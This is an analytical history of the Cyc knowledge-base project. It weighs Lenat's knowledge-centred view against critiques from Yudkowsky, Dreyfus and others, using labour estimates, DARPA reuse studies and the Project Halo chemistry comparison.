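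Lenat also accused his own critics of physics envy. Yudkowsky could have replied that Lenat and Feigenbaum's "Knowledge is All There Is Hypothesis" tried to explain intelligence by one thing too. Lenat would presumably have answered that a million different pieces of knowledge are the opposite of a simple equation. The two men agreed that intelligence was complicated, but they disagreed about whether the complexity lay in a mind's knowledge, as Lenat expected, or in the mechanisms that use that knowledge, as Yudkowsky expected.

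Lenat had given up EURISKO, a program that changed itself, for Cyc, which people had to change. EURISKO was therefore also closer to the seed AI that Yudkowsky hoped to build. When he announced the second version of his document, Yudkowsky described such a system as one "that can understand and rewrite its own source code". According to Reed in 2002, Cyc had no self-modifying code or goal-directed behaviour, and it did not start tasks on its own.

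However, Yudkowsky's admiration rested on little evidence. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a later appeal to programmers, complained that Lenat had never released the source code despite requests. The appeal's author had read one of the published papers on EURISKO and still could not tell what the program's main loop looked like. It was 2023 before programmers reported finding what seemed to be the code in public archives. Yudkowsky therefore had to rely mostly on Lenat's account of what EURISKO had done. He accepted most of that account, but not Lenat's conclusion that the program had stopped because it knew too little.

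### What the builders would still design by hand

Goertzel shared the view that Cyc had the wrong kind of knowledge, but he was less hostile. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that the reasoning and knowledge in Cyc "just scratches the surface of the dynamic knowledge" that a mind requires. Separately from representation, they complained that encoding common sense had turned out to be so much work that Cyc soon moved away from general intelligence, and that Cycorp had no systematic programme for building an autonomous and creative system. However, they reported that Reed had told them about a new project, CognitiveCyc, meant to push Cyc in that direction.

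The book had been in preparation since at least 2002, but this passage does not show what Goertzel thought of Cyc in the late 1990s, when he ran an AI company called Webmind. When he and Pennachin wrote the passage, they thought the Cyc knowledge base might eventually be useful to a mature AGI. Yudkowsky, in contrast, called semantic nets "poisonous to AI research".

Voss took a third route with a2i2, a design that Goertzel and Pennachin placed loosely among neural networks. It combined several learning algorithms and imitated biological networks at a fairly high level, without copying their details. Voss argued for this approach in "Essentials of General Intelligence", a chapter in the same book. A system that learns its knowledge in this way has no list of English names to replace with codes. But Voss's preference for learning is not in itself a claim about what was wrong with Cyc, and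 it does not show that he accepted all of Yudkowsky's argument.

These plans involved a good deal of design by hand. They differed from Cyc, and from one another, in what people would have to supply:

| Plan | What people would design | What the system would acquire |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat's | CycL, the inference engine and the first million or so assertions | More knowledge, by reading and then by experiment |
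| Yudkowsky's | Senses, and the machinery for concepts, thoughts and deliberation | Concepts from sensory experience, then improvements to its own code |
| Goertzel and Pennachin's | A common form for different kinds of knowledge, methods of inference and a way of dividing attention | Knowledge from interaction and from data, then changes to itself |
| Voss's | A set of cooperating learning algorithms | Knowledge through learning |

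Yudkowsky's plan may have required the most design. He thought of intelligence as many specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body, which can't function without a heart. An AI would therefore need all of its main parts from the beginning, even if each was primitive, and would start out as what he called a "complete but imbecilic mind". Human designers can add several parts at once because, unlike evolution, they can plan what the parts will later be for.

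The first two steps in Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) were to get the parts working separately, and then to get them all working together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, one that the designers had worked out and prepared for in advance. He did not expect this to require a project on the scale of Cyc. In a note in his strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he wrote that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible with fewer resources than he had previously thought.

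McDermott's warning applies to these plans too. A learned concept may not need an English name, but Yudkowsky's design had parts with names such as "deliberation", and Goertzel and Pennachin had a mechanism for "attention". These designs might be less convincing if their parts were called G0034 and G0035. Until somebody built the parts and showed what they did, the names indicated only what the designers intended, much as `Ball` and `Red` did in Cyc.

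### Hanson's defence of Lenat in 2008

Robin Hanson took Lenat's side in an online debate with Yudkowsky in December 2008. Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues later collected the debate in a book, where Hanson's essay is titled "I Heart Cyc". By 2008 the two men were mainly arguing about how quickly an AI might improve itself. Cyc came up because Yudkowsky had written that EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat had then started "wasting his life on Cyc".

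Hanson objected that Lenat had a theory of why EURISKO stopped, and that Yudkowsky should at least explain what was wrong with it. Lenat's theory was that AI researchers overrate architecture, and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Hanson argued that anyone who thinks Lenat built the best AI ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it.

This argument is reasonable, because Lenat knew EURISKO better than anyone, but it isn't decisive, because inventors can be wrong about why their inventions fail. Lenat had also given representation a larger role in 1984, when he and Brown argued that changes to heuristics were rarely useful while the heuristics were plain Lisp code, and that EURISKO did better because it had a new language in which such changes usually made sense. This partly supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on design, but it doesn't explain why EURISKO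 stopped, since the program already had the better language.

Yudkowsky replied only with a list of his own essays, including one on artificial addition. Hanson took the essays' main points to be that it is better for a system to generate specific facts from general principles than to be told them all, and that a lot of hidden machinery lies behind the words people use. He doubted that anyone at Cycorp would disagree. That is plausible for the first point, because Cyc's staff always preferred general assertions. The second is harder to reconcile with Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that AI already had all the reasoning methods it needed.

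Yudkowsky and Lenat both thought EURISKO had been limited by a lack of knowledge. Yudkowsky wrote that the program had lacked "insight", by which he meant abstract knowledge that lets people move quickly through a large number of possibilities. Unlike Lenat, he did not think people could type in what was missing.

Yudkowsky then argued that people could train a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", in that order, but could not explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. He considered a chimpanzee's mind far more sophisticated than Cyc. Hanson answered that computers already did many things that nobody can train chimpanzees to do. He thought researchers should begin with whichever weak ability was most likely to lead to stronger ones, which might be answering questions from an encyclopedia. The chimpanzee example illustrates well that producing a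 sentence is different from understanding it, but it does not show that researchers must build something like a chimpanzee's mind before they can build anything better.

Another participant compared Cyc's assertions to a dollar bill dropped on an island where nobody has seen money. The bill has value only among people who accept it, and he argued that a string of symbols is knowledge only for a system that can use it to better achieve its goals. He gave the example of the board game Go. Hundreds of books of Go problems helped people play better, but he said that nobody had yet written a program that played as well as a strong amateur. He thought the difficult part was making a program that could use the information.

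Hanson thought AI systems should be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, because Cyc is more orderly. Language models later learned to use ordinary writing first. Hanson also suggested a test of whether Cyc's contents had value apart from its design. If knowing a lot is nearly as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to translate Cyc's knowledge into their own representations, since no other source was as large and well integrated.

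One commenter answered that no large, independent AI project had ever used Cyc's knowledge base, and concluded that it probably contained little of value. Another thought nobody had got far enough to need it. Neither conclusion is safe, because Cycorp kept most of the knowledge base to itself until OpenCyc, so few outsiders could have used it for most of Cyc's history. Hanson thought Cyc contained so small a fraction of common sense that it gave little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

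### What the diagnosis predicted

Someone who wants to build the next system has a reason to blame the design of the last one: if the design was at fault, the goal is still within reach and a new design deserves a chance. Lenat himself had blamed EURISKO's design when he explained why it needed to give way to Cyc. In their survey, Goertzel and Pennachin found a fault in each of the large projects before theirs: the General Problem Solver was too rigid, SOAR (a program based on a general theory of human thought) had no real autonomy, and Japan's Fifth Generation project lacked a theory of mind. These criticisms may all be correct, but it also seems easy to find a fault in a project that has already disappointed people.

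Yudkowsky recognized that a project's failure alone cannot show which of its many missing features it needed. He wrote that there was at least one reason to think intelligence without senses was a bad approach: researchers had tried it and it had not worked. But he added that one could say the same of intelligence that did not walk on two legs. He therefore relied on his theory of what senses do for thinking, rather than on the record of earlier programs.

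The diagnosis predates Cyc's delay. McDermott published the renaming test eight years before Cyc began, and Harnad published his comparison with a dictionary in 1990. But Yudkowsky's first document on seed AI appeared in 1998, about three years after Lenat had expected Cyc to begin learning by reading, so he can't take credit for predicting that failure.

For the same reason, Cyc's missed dates don't support the builders' view over those of other critics. Finney called Cyc a "massive failure" in June 2002 without relying on any theory of representation. He listed what Lenat had promised in 1990 and 1995 and found almost none of it in use. He concluded that AI as a whole had no proven strategy, a conclusion that applied to seed AI as much as to Cyc.

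Yudkowsky's distinction between "cause" and "ball" led to a prediction that someone could have tested on Cyc. A tester could have picked fifty terms for order, cause and classification, and fifty for things people can see and touch, each with about ten assertions, and asked questions about all of them that nobody had prepared for. Cyc should have done about equally badly on both groups if it just had too little knowledge, but noticeably worse on the things people see and touch if Yudkowsky was right. The tester could have repeated this after the staff had added another ninety assertions for each term. Lenat would have expected a clear improvement in both groups, and Yudkowsky only in the abstract one.

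The result would have needed careful interpretation, because terms for physical things might just need more assertions than abstract ones. Dreyfus would also have predicted the same pattern, because he thought everyday understanding depends on skill. But Yudkowsky would have had difficulty explaining equal improvement in both groups.

The builders could also have tested the diagnosis by building a small system with grounded concepts and showing that it could handle objects and questions its designers had not chosen or prepared it for. Yudkowsky's choreographed thought would not have been enough, because the designers would have arranged the result beforehand. Lenat and Feigenbaum had dismissed one of Lenat's own early programs for the same reason.

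The strongest claim in the diagnosis was that links between symbols can never add up to understanding. If so, no program that receives only symbols should be able to answer a wide range of new questions about balls and colours, however many symbols it receives. This would apply to programs that learn from text as well as to those, like Cyc, whose knowledge people type in, because written words are also symbols that a program knows only by their relations to one another. A weaker claim, that people can't write down enough of the right links by hand, could still be true if a program that learned from text succeeded. Yudkowsky did not have to choose between the two claims around 2000, because no program of either kind came close to succeeding.

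## Whether hand-coding became cheaper as Cyc grew

Lenat expected each new assertion to take less labour as the knowledge base grew, because the general concepts it depended on would already be there, while skeptics such as Dreyfus expected it to take more, because there would be more for a new fact to conflict with. Lenat could have accepted no change in the early years, since he expected little from Cyc before it reached critical mass. But by 1995 he thought the project was approaching the point at which learning would take over, so the labour per assertion should have begun to fall from about then.

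### Assertions per person-year

The published totals seem to support the skeptics. In 1995 Cyc had about a million assertions after 100 person-years of work, or 10,000 per person-year. By the spring of 2002 it had gained about half a million more after about 500 more person-years, or 1,000 per person-year. If a person-year is 2,000 hours, an assertion took 12 minutes on average before 1995 and two hours afterwards.

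This comparison is unfair to Cyc. Some of the later labour went into the inference engine and customer contracts. Cycorp's staff also merged assertions, which improves the knowledge base but lowers the count.

Other work probably can't account for the entire fall in assertions per person-year. For each assertion to have taken as much labor as before, the staff would have had to enter the extra half a million in 50 person-years and spend the other 450 on something else. Even if the twenty or so philosophers among Cycorp's 65 employees were the only people writing assertions, and did nothing else, they would have worked about 150 of the 500 person-years and entered a little over 3,000 assertions each per year, less than a third of the earlier rate.

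The starting figures are a bigger problem. Lenat may have counted only part of his staff in the 100 person-years. If Finney was right about the 1994 clean-up, it left Cyc with about half a million assertions, not a million. The table shows how each correction changes the result. It uses 300 person-years as a guess at the full effort by the mid-1990s and leaves the 2002 totals unchanged.

| Assumption | Assertions per person-year before | Assertions per person-year after |
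|---|---|---|
| Totals as published | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300 person-years of early work instead of 100 | 3,300 | 1,700 |
| 500,000 early assertions instead of a million | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Both corrections | 1,700 | 3,300 |

The rate still falls with either correction alone, but rises with both. The totals therefore don't show whether hand-coding became more or less efficient. They are evidence against a dramatic improvement, though, because even in the last row the rate only doubles.

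### Minutes and dollars

In 2022 Lenat recalled an estimate that each rule took about 80 minutes, including getting the knowledge from people and testing and debugging the rule. At that rate one person could write about 1,500 rules a year, and a million rules would have taken about 670 person-years, more than the whole project had used by 2002. So most of Cyc's assertions must have been quicker to enter, and many were presumably simple facts, such as that surgeons are doctors.

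The average time per assertion depends on the mix of facts and rules. Suppose a fact takes five minutes and a rule takes 80. If a tenth of the assertions are rules, the average is about 12 minutes, and if half are, it is more than 40. The staff could have become much slower on average by finishing the easy facts and moving on to rules, even if neither kind had become harder to write.

The estimates in dollars differ even more. In 2002, Stanford Magazine reported a cost of $60 million, which comes to $40 per assertion if divided by 1.5 million assertions. The University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025) give $120 million, about 1,000 person-years and 21 million axioms and rules as of June 2017, or less than $6 per axiom or rule.

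Labour did not become cheaper between 2002 and 2017, as a person-year cost about $100,000 on the earlier figures and $120,000 on the later ones. The cost per assertion fell because the number of assertions grew fourteenfold while spending doubled. Over that period, Cyc would have gained nearly 50,000 assertions per person-year, or one from each employee every two and a half minutes of work. Nobody could write rules that quickly, but Cycorp had developed ways to take in data from the internet, and a program that imports a table of cities can add thousands of assertions at once.

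In 2023, Lenat and Marcus nevertheless described Cyc's tens of millions of assertions as hand-written, and put the labour at 2,000 person-years. At 80 minutes each, 20 million rules would have taken about 13,000 person-years. Either most of these assertions were much simpler than the rules in Lenat's estimate, or people did not enter them one at a time. The fall from $40 to $6 is therefore poor evidence that hand-coding had become seven times cheaper.

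The slides also repeat an early estimate that the whole project would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years, or about 700 rules per person-year. By that standard, the rate after 1995 of 1,000 assertions per person-year is roughly as expected, and Lenat's figure for the first eleven years is the outlier.

### The DARPA study of reuse

A better test would measure how much of the knowledge needed for one task its builders could take from what already existed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded such tests in its High-Performance Knowledge Bases programme, which ran from 1997 to 1999 and aimed to make knowledge bases faster to build. Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999), in *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, studied reuse in the programme's first year. They measured reuse as k/n, where n is the number of terms a task requires and k is the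 number of those terms the builders can take from an existing knowledge base. They found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much the builders used it.

SRI International, a research institute in California, applied the same measure to its own part of the programme over two years. *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000) describes the work. The task was to answer the kind of questions that government analysts ask about an international crisis. SRI's researchers started from an "upper ontology", a collection of about 3,000 very general terms taken from Cyc and another knowledge base. Nobody had designed it for this task.

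The organisers released a crisis scenario some months before the first year's test and sample questions several weeks before. On the first day they gave the systems 110 new questions. The builders then had four days to improve the systems. The organisers retested them on the same questions and added similar new ones to check whether the improvements were general. They then changed the scenario and repeated the process. Experts graded the answers for correctness, explanation and use of sources.

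One question was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the fall of the Shah. The upper ontology had no term for ballistic missiles, so the researchers added one under the existing term "weapons". They could reuse the relations that link an action to its performer and to the device used, and the terms for saying that one time comes after another. For questions about the risks of an action, they reused three relations about causes, benefits and harms, and added two for what an action might cause or prevent.

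The upper ontology contained about 15% of the terms and simple structural statements that SRI needed. The knowledge base from the first year contained about 35%, and the knowledge base just before testing contained about 80%. The upper ontology had everything needed to describe time, and paths such as a pipeline from one place to another. It was less complete for space, actions and interests. For example, it could represent one country bordering another, but it had no terms for "eastern" or "western".

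These results partly support Lenat. Cyc's makers had worked out how to describe time, and people with a quite different problem could use the result without adding anything. But most of the reusable knowledge came from earlier work on the same subject. If every term takes the same effort to create and reuse takes none, the upper ontology would have saved SRI about 15% of the work of creating terms. That saving is useful, but far from enough to let people add any new subject with little work.

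Reusing the ontology also required the researchers to translate it from Cycorp's language, study it, and select the part they needed. They began with 446 of its 16,434 axioms and had 2,544 in their final selection. Chaudhri and colleagues thought that trying to agree on all of it would have wasted effort. They also noticed that people who build knowledge bases prefer their own way of representing things to other people's.

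Even groups on the same team made different choices. SRI and a Stanford group both needed to describe one party supporting another's action, such as a terrorist attack. They could treat supporting an attack as a separate kind of action, or they could add a link called "supports" between one action and another. Both are reasonable, but rules written for one will not work with the other, and the two groups had to meet to agree on the link. Conflicts like this could make a knowledge base take more work to extend as it grows. Chaudhri and colleagues expected them to become rarer if everyone started from a shared ontology, which Lenat hoped Cyc would provide.

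The speed of SRI's work seems to support Lenat more strongly. Not counting axioms taken from earlier knowledge bases, the researchers added about 5,500 in the first year and 17,500 in the second. However, many questions had the same form, so SRI used templates for the axioms that answered them. Someone could type one short line connecting an action, such as imposing sanctions, with an interest, such as deterring threats, and a program could expand it into two much longer axioms. The templates inflated the count, but they also saved labour. People with little training could fill them in, and once the researchers had debugged one example of a template, further examples needed no debugging. Within a well-understood pattern, then, new knowledge did take less work to add, and interactions did not hinder that work.

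SRI's knowledge base also more than doubled in size during the first year's testing. The builders could work quickly because they could see from the test questions what was missing. Cyc's staff had no such questions for common sense and had to think of the gaps themselves, which may be one reason a rule took them 80 minutes.

The study leaves out most of Cyc. The upper ontology contained no rules, so SRI could not test whether Cyc's rules saved work. Chaudhri and colleagues thought rules would be harder to reuse than categories, because differences in representation would matter more. The measure k/n also counts terms and statements rather than hours of work.

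### The circle between reading and knowing

Lenat expected reading to reduce the work of hand-coding the most, but he also argued that reading already required much of the knowledge it was supposed to supply. In his 1995 article, he called this a "chicken-and-egg" relationship.

Even a program that reads badly can help people add to its knowledge if they check its work. Suppose it takes 12 minutes to enter an assertion by hand and two minutes to check one that Cyc has drafted from a text, and that the person enters the assertion by hand whenever the draft is wrong. The drafts save time if more than one in six is right. If the plan was working, a larger share of drafts should have been right as Cyc learned more, and the average time per assertion should have been falling well before Cyc could read by itself.

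DARPA's next programme, Rapid Knowledge Formation, started in 2000 and came close to testing this. Its aim was for experts in other subjects to enter what they knew without training in logic. *KRAKEN* (Matthews 2004), Cycorp's final report, describes the tools the company contributed. An expert could type a sentence, and Cyc would prompt them to clarify anything unclear. If the expert asked whether Americans eat dogs, for instance, Cyc might prompt them to specify whether "dogs" meant the animals or hot dogs, and then whether the question was about all Americans or just some.

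| Test | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1, molecular biology | Four experts | Three rules of mediocre quality over several weeks |
| Year 2, military plans | Two military experts | About 11 facts an hour, and ten rules in five days |
| Year 3, before the final test | Military experts | 30 to 33 assertions an hour |
| Year 3, final test on terrain | Three military experts | 40 to 52 assertions an hour |
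| Year 3, for comparison | Three of Cycorp's ontologists, who were experts in logic | 13 to 37 assertions an hour |

By the third year, people with no training in logic were entering assertions at least as fast as Cycorp's specialists, although the specialists' assertions may have been more complex. This was a success because Cyc no longer depended entirely on a few dozen philosophers and logicians.

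Much of the improvement may have come from the tools, and the unit being counted had changed again. In the final test, the experts drew flowcharts. A box might contain a question, such as whether there was high ground within a certain distance of a route, and an arrow led to the next question if the answer was yes. The software turned the drawing and the questions behind it into assertions. The three experts produced 2,251 assertions from 54 boxes and 72 arrows, or about 18 for each box or arrow. The hourly rate therefore depended heavily on how many assertions the software used to record a diagram.

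The rates also suggest that typing was not what made Cyc slow. A specialist who entered 13 to 37 assertions an hour all year would produce between 26,000 and 74,000, but the totals for 1995 to 2002 suggest 1,000 per person-year. Most of the time must have gone into deciding what to write, fixing it, or other work, so faster ways of entering knowledge would not have helped much.

Rules remained difficult to write. In the second year, the two military experts each wrote one per working day. *KRAKEN* described writing rules as very hard, often too hard even for junior knowledge engineers, so the result was still encouraging. *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF*, a report on another part of the programme, proposed having experts describe examples, which is easier than writing rules, and letting a program work out the rule. That would have moved some of the work from hand-coding to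 learning.

The flowcharts made rules easier to write by limiting what the experts could say. Experts could join conditions with "and", but they could not use "or", "not", "if" or "every". Lenat's team had given up frames around 1990 partly because common sense is hard to express without such words. Cycorp's ontologists also had to prepare the subject in advance, correct places where an expert had confused a kind of thing with a single example, and write the rules that made the flowcharts run.

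Cyc's existing knowledge saved some work. Cyc could use what it knew about similar concepts to suggest questions to ask about a new one. When one expert was combining two queries, Cyc had already ruled out nine of the twelve ways to match their parts. Lenat had expected this kind of help, but the hourly rates do not show how much of the gain came from it and how much from better screens and menus.

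Cyc may also have been growing faster by then. Matthews reported more than 2.2 million assertions, 700,000 more than in the spring of 2002. If Cycorp still had about 65 employees, that would be about 5,000 new assertions per person-year, five times the rate suggested by the totals for 1995 to 2002. This is the best sign in the totals that each assertion had come to take less labor. But Rapid Knowledge Formation accounted for only about 133,000 of Cyc's assertions, and the rest may have included imported data.

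Cyc had made less progress in reading. Lenat's proposal for the project had listed a deep understanding of text among its thirteen goals. By the end, Cyc was good at interpreting phrases and fairly good at simple sentences, but it could not attach a deep meaning to most of what people normally write. It had over 28,000 root words, but could translate little more than 5,000 of them into CycL. It also could not connect a pronoun to something in an earlier sentence, so it still could not handle the example that Lenat and Dreyfus had argued about, "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Cyc now had more than two million assertions, though Lenat had once thought one million would be enough for it to start learning by reading.

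Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, avoided logic almost entirely. Push Singh and colleagues began it in 1999 and asked volunteers on the web to enter everyday facts in plain English. By 2002 they had collected about 450,000, nearly as many as Cyc had gained since 1995, and the volunteers worked for free. So getting people to state common sense was neither difficult nor expensive.

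Most of the work in Cyc went into turning such statements into something the inference engine could use. A volunteer can write that dogs bite and trust readers to understand that most dogs seldom do. Someone who enters this in CycL has to decide whether it means that all dogs bite or that dogs are able to bite, and how it fits with everything Cyc already contains about dogs. Singh's team later gave volunteers sentences with blanks to fill in, which made the answers easier for a program to analyse but restricted what people could say. Cyc could have benefited from the free-form sentences only if its staff had translated them one at a time or if it had already been able to read them.

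## Whether the representation was at fault

If the builders were right, cheaper data entry would not have saved Cyc, because its staff were entering knowledge in a form that could never produce understanding. Lenat thought the form was good enough. He later said that his team had met about 150 technical problems, solved them all by 1990, and then only had to add knowledge. One way to judge between these views is to examine why Cyc made its mistakes.

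### What outsiders found

Vaughan Pratt, who questioned Cyc in 1994, told Stanford Magazine that it knew soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but "doesn't know that you die without food". Cyc may have lacked this fact, which someone could have typed in within minutes. Or it may have contained three more general facts that imply it and failed to combine them: people are animals, animals need food, and an animal that goes without something it needs will die. A visitor would have seen the same failure in either case.

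In *Evaluating CYC* (2016), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, listed the questions someone would have to ask about such a failure. The first was whether Cyc contained the necessary knowledge. If it did, the inference engine's methods might be too weak, the computation might take too long, or Cyc might select an invalid answer instead. If it did not, the next question was how much work it would take to add the knowledge without spoiling other answers.

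Outsiders could not easily answer these questions. Davis had heard that newcomers found Cyc hard to use and even harder to look inside, so any evaluation would need Cycorp's help. He found surprisingly few published examples of Cyc's reasoning. Most only combined facts about categories with restrictions on which kinds of thing a word can apply to, as when Cyc concluded that anthrax cannot poison People magazine.

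Davis assumed that nearly everything in Cyc was true, since people had entered it by hand. Its coverage of common sense was harder to measure. Cox (2005), in *Assessing the Utility of ResearchCyc in Recognizing Textual Entailment*, examined this for ResearchCyc, a version of Cyc that academics could use, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Cox's crucial question was how often ResearchCyc had enough information to draw the inference.

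A task like this is harder than it looks, because one inference often needs several facts. Suppose a program reads that a firm bought a factory in Lyon and has to decide whether the firm owns property in France. It needs to know that buyers become owners, that factories are property and that Lyon is in France. If a knowledge base contains a proportion *c* of the relevant facts, and an inference needs *k* of them, the chance that it has them all is about *c<sup>k</sup>*:

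| Share of facts present | Inferences needing three facts | Inferences needing five facts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 3% |
| 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% |

This assumes the facts are independent, which they are not, but it supports Lenat on one point. A knowledge base could contain half of common sense and still fail most tests, even if nothing was wrong with its representation.

The kind of fact matters as well. According to Davis, the last public version of OpenCyc, from 2012, had about two million facts, mostly about which things belong to which categories. A program could learn from these that a factory is a building, but not what happens when somebody drops a glass. Researchers who needed knowledge about the world used Wikipedia or various dictionaries and databases, and very few outside Cycorp used Cyc. Davis found this as odd as mathematicians ignoring Mathematica and trying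 to extract algebra from Wikipedia. He didn't rule out that the researchers were neglecting something valuable.

### Failures with different causes

Some of Cyc's mistakes could be explained in more than one way. An American news magazine reported in 2003 that Cyc, while working out how terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam, once proposed a thousand trained dolphins carrying explosives. Dolphins could not reach the dam, which is in a desert. Yudkowsky could have blamed Cyc's lack of a mental picture of the dam and its surroundings, while Lenat could have blamed a few missing assertions about where dolphins live and how far the dam is from the sea.

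Badly chosen concepts cause a different kind of trouble, which adding true facts can make worse. In 1991 Wallich described an example from another researcher's program. The program translated "X fell" as "gravity carried X downward". It also had a rule that someone who falls into a river, can't swim and has no friends to help will drown. Gravity has no arms or legs to swim with and no friends, so when somebody fell into a river, the program concluded that gravity had drowned. More facts about rivers would not have helped, because the mistake was to treat gravity as something that could fall in. Copeland found Cyc's own treatment of substances and causes disappointing for similar reasons.

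The best way to tell these causes apart is to make a repair and see how many other mistakes it fixes.

| Failure | Likely cause | Repair that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc did not know that people die without food | A missing assertion, or one the engine did not use | Enter the fact, then ask about water and air |
| Cyc treated gold as the set of all gold objects | A badly chosen concept | Redefine substances, then recheck the assertions about them |
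| Cyc's general theorem prover kept timing out | Slow inference | Give the same knowledge to faster, specialised programs |
| Cyc proposed an attack by dolphins | Missing assertions, or no way to picture the scene | Enter where dolphins live, then change the animal and the target |

If a few general assertions also stopped Cyc from proposing sharks at the dam or camels at sea, Lenat's explanation would be enough. If the staff had to repair each new scene separately, his critics would have a better case, though Dreyfus and Yudkowsky could both cite that result as support. Of these failures, only the dolphin one gives much support to the idea that Cyc needed senses.

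### Project Halo

Project Halo compared Cyc with two other hand-built systems on the same task. Vulcan, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's company, started the project in 2002. Vulcan wanted to build a "Digital Aristotle", a program that could tutor students in science and help researchers with subjects outside their own. In a six-month pilot, three teams received 70 pages of an introductory chemistry textbook and 50 sample questions, and had four months to encode the chemistry. The teams came from Cycorp, from Ontoprise, and from SRI International with partners at Boeing and the University of Texas.

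Vulcan then took charge of the systems and released 100 new questions modelled on the Advanced Placement exam, which American secondary-school students take to earn university credit. The teams had two weeks to translate the questions into their logical languages, and a committee checked that the translations neither added nor left out information. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

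| | Cycorp | SRI | Ontoprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge | About 14,000 concepts from Cyc | A library of general concepts | None |
| People encoding the chemistry | Knowledge engineers | Knowledge engineers and four chemists | Knowledge engineers |
| Multiple choice (50 marks) | Slightly over 50% | About 70% | About 70% |
| Detailed answers (80 marks) | Slightly ahead | Behind Cycorp | Behind Cycorp |
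| Free-form answers (38 marks) | Behind SRI | Clearly ahead | Behind SRI |
| Time to run the exam | Just over 12 hours | 5 hours | 2 hours |
| Time after later improvements | About 27 hours | 30 minutes | 9 minutes |

Most of the professors gave all three systems more than 40% for correct answers, close to the average human result. Vulcan had expected lower scores, since it had privately set the exam to expose the weaknesses of such systems. Overall, SRI came slightly ahead of Ontoprise, which came slightly ahead of Cycorp.

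Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times larger than either of the others, but the teams found no measurable benefit from the extra knowledge. The free-form questions should have given Cyc its best chance, because some required a little common sense. One was why tap water conducts electricity well when pure water does not. But SRI did clearly better on these questions, which surprised the organisers.

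Some of Cycorp's lost marks had little to do with its representation. On a multiple-choice question, its program first tried to prove one of the five answers and, if that failed, tried to rule out the others. It sometimes gave several answers and got no mark. The other teams had decided beforehand which approach to use for each question. If Cycorp had matched their 70% on these questions, it would have gained about ten of the 168 marks, or six percentage points, which might have changed the teams' ranking. SRI also had the advantage of chemists, who had condensed the 70 pages into a 35-page summary of terms and laws. The other teams said afterwards that they would use subject experts if they did it again.

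Cycorp did worst on explanations. Cyc could describe any step of its reasoning in English, but some of its explanations ran to more than 16 pages because they included so many steps. The professors rarely found mistakes in them, but complained that trivial arithmetic obscured the chemistry. Cyc could not identify the steps a chemist would take for granted, even though its makers had spent twenty years trying to write down that kind of knowledge.

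The teams then tried to find the cause of every lost mark. They often found that they had encoded the wrong knowledge, left out an assumption, or stated something too generally or too narrowly. Five questions defeated all three systems. One of them asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a weak acid. The usual shortcut is to multiply the acid's constant by its concentration and take the square root:

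√(1.3 × 10<sup>−10</sup> × 10<sup>−5</sup>) ≈ 3.6 × 10<sup>−8</sup>

The shortcut gives a pH of about 7.4, which is alkaline and therefore impossible for an acid. The task was to explain what had gone wrong. The shortcut leaves out the hydrogen ions that come from water, which matter when the acid supplies so few. A program that applies the shortcut correctly will still fail unless it can also examine its own method.

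Another question was how the small 3 in HNO<sub>3</sub> differs from a 3 written in front of the formula. All three systems contained the necessary knowledge, but none had a way to compare two things and report how they differed. This is a small piece of evidence against Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim that AI already had the reasoning methods it needed, though Lenat could fairly have answered that such a method would not be hard to add.

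The work cost each team about $10,000 per page, or $700,000 for the 70 pages. At that rate, a 650-page textbook would cost $6.5 million. The estimate is too rough to show whether Cycorp saved any money by starting with more knowledge.

Halo was a good test of whether Cyc's size and richer language gave it an advantage over similar systems, at least on a narrow subject and in a short time. It could not show whether logic was the wrong choice, because all three teams used hand-written logical knowledge and deduction. All three languages could express most of the chemistry. The subject also suited the systems, because textbook authors had already stated its laws and the organisers had avoided topics that depended on diagrams or uncertain reasoning. People translated the questions, so none of the systems had to read English.

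In 2019 Lenat gave an example more favourable to Cyc. He said that a project with the Cleveland Clinic had required 120,000 new assertions, about half a percent of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in its answers had been there already. This suggests a great deal of reuse, more than in DARPA's earlier study. But Cyc might use ten general assertions to reach a conclusion that a simpler program stores as one, so the percentage doesn't show that a smaller medical system would have done worse.

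### Why Cyc had so many reasoners

Cyc took so long in Halo partly because its knowledge base was so large. Lenat's team had been trying to keep searches short since the 1980s, mainly by adding special-purpose reasoners.

Suppose someone asks whether Rex, a spaniel, is an oak. A general theorem prover looks for any rule that might help show something isn't an oak, including rules about height, leaves and location, and each rule gives it further questions to answer. A program specialised for categories just lists the kinds that include spaniels and the kinds that include oaks, then looks for two that exclude each other, such as animals and plants. With ten kinds in each list, it checks at most 100 pairs.

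By 2007 Cyc also had four programs that chose among these reasoners and one that directed the overall strategy. The reasoners posted partial results in a shared store, called a blackboard, so that others could continue the work. Users could adjust more than 150 settings, such as the time limit and the number of backward steps. The team eventually found six combinations of settings with which Cyc could answer almost all of the team's test queries.

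After Lenat's team switched off the general theorem prover, it could no longer rely on a general program to work out how to use knowledge that people had stated once, in a general logic. In that sense the representation was at fault, since Cyc became usable only after people stored the same knowledge in other forms and wrote programs to work with them.

The result fits the objections of McDermott and Dreyfus better than Yudkowsky's, which concerned a different fault, the lack of grounding for Cyc's symbols. Connecting the symbols to a camera would not have made the theorem prover any faster, and Cyc's specialised reasoners still worked with ungrounded symbols.

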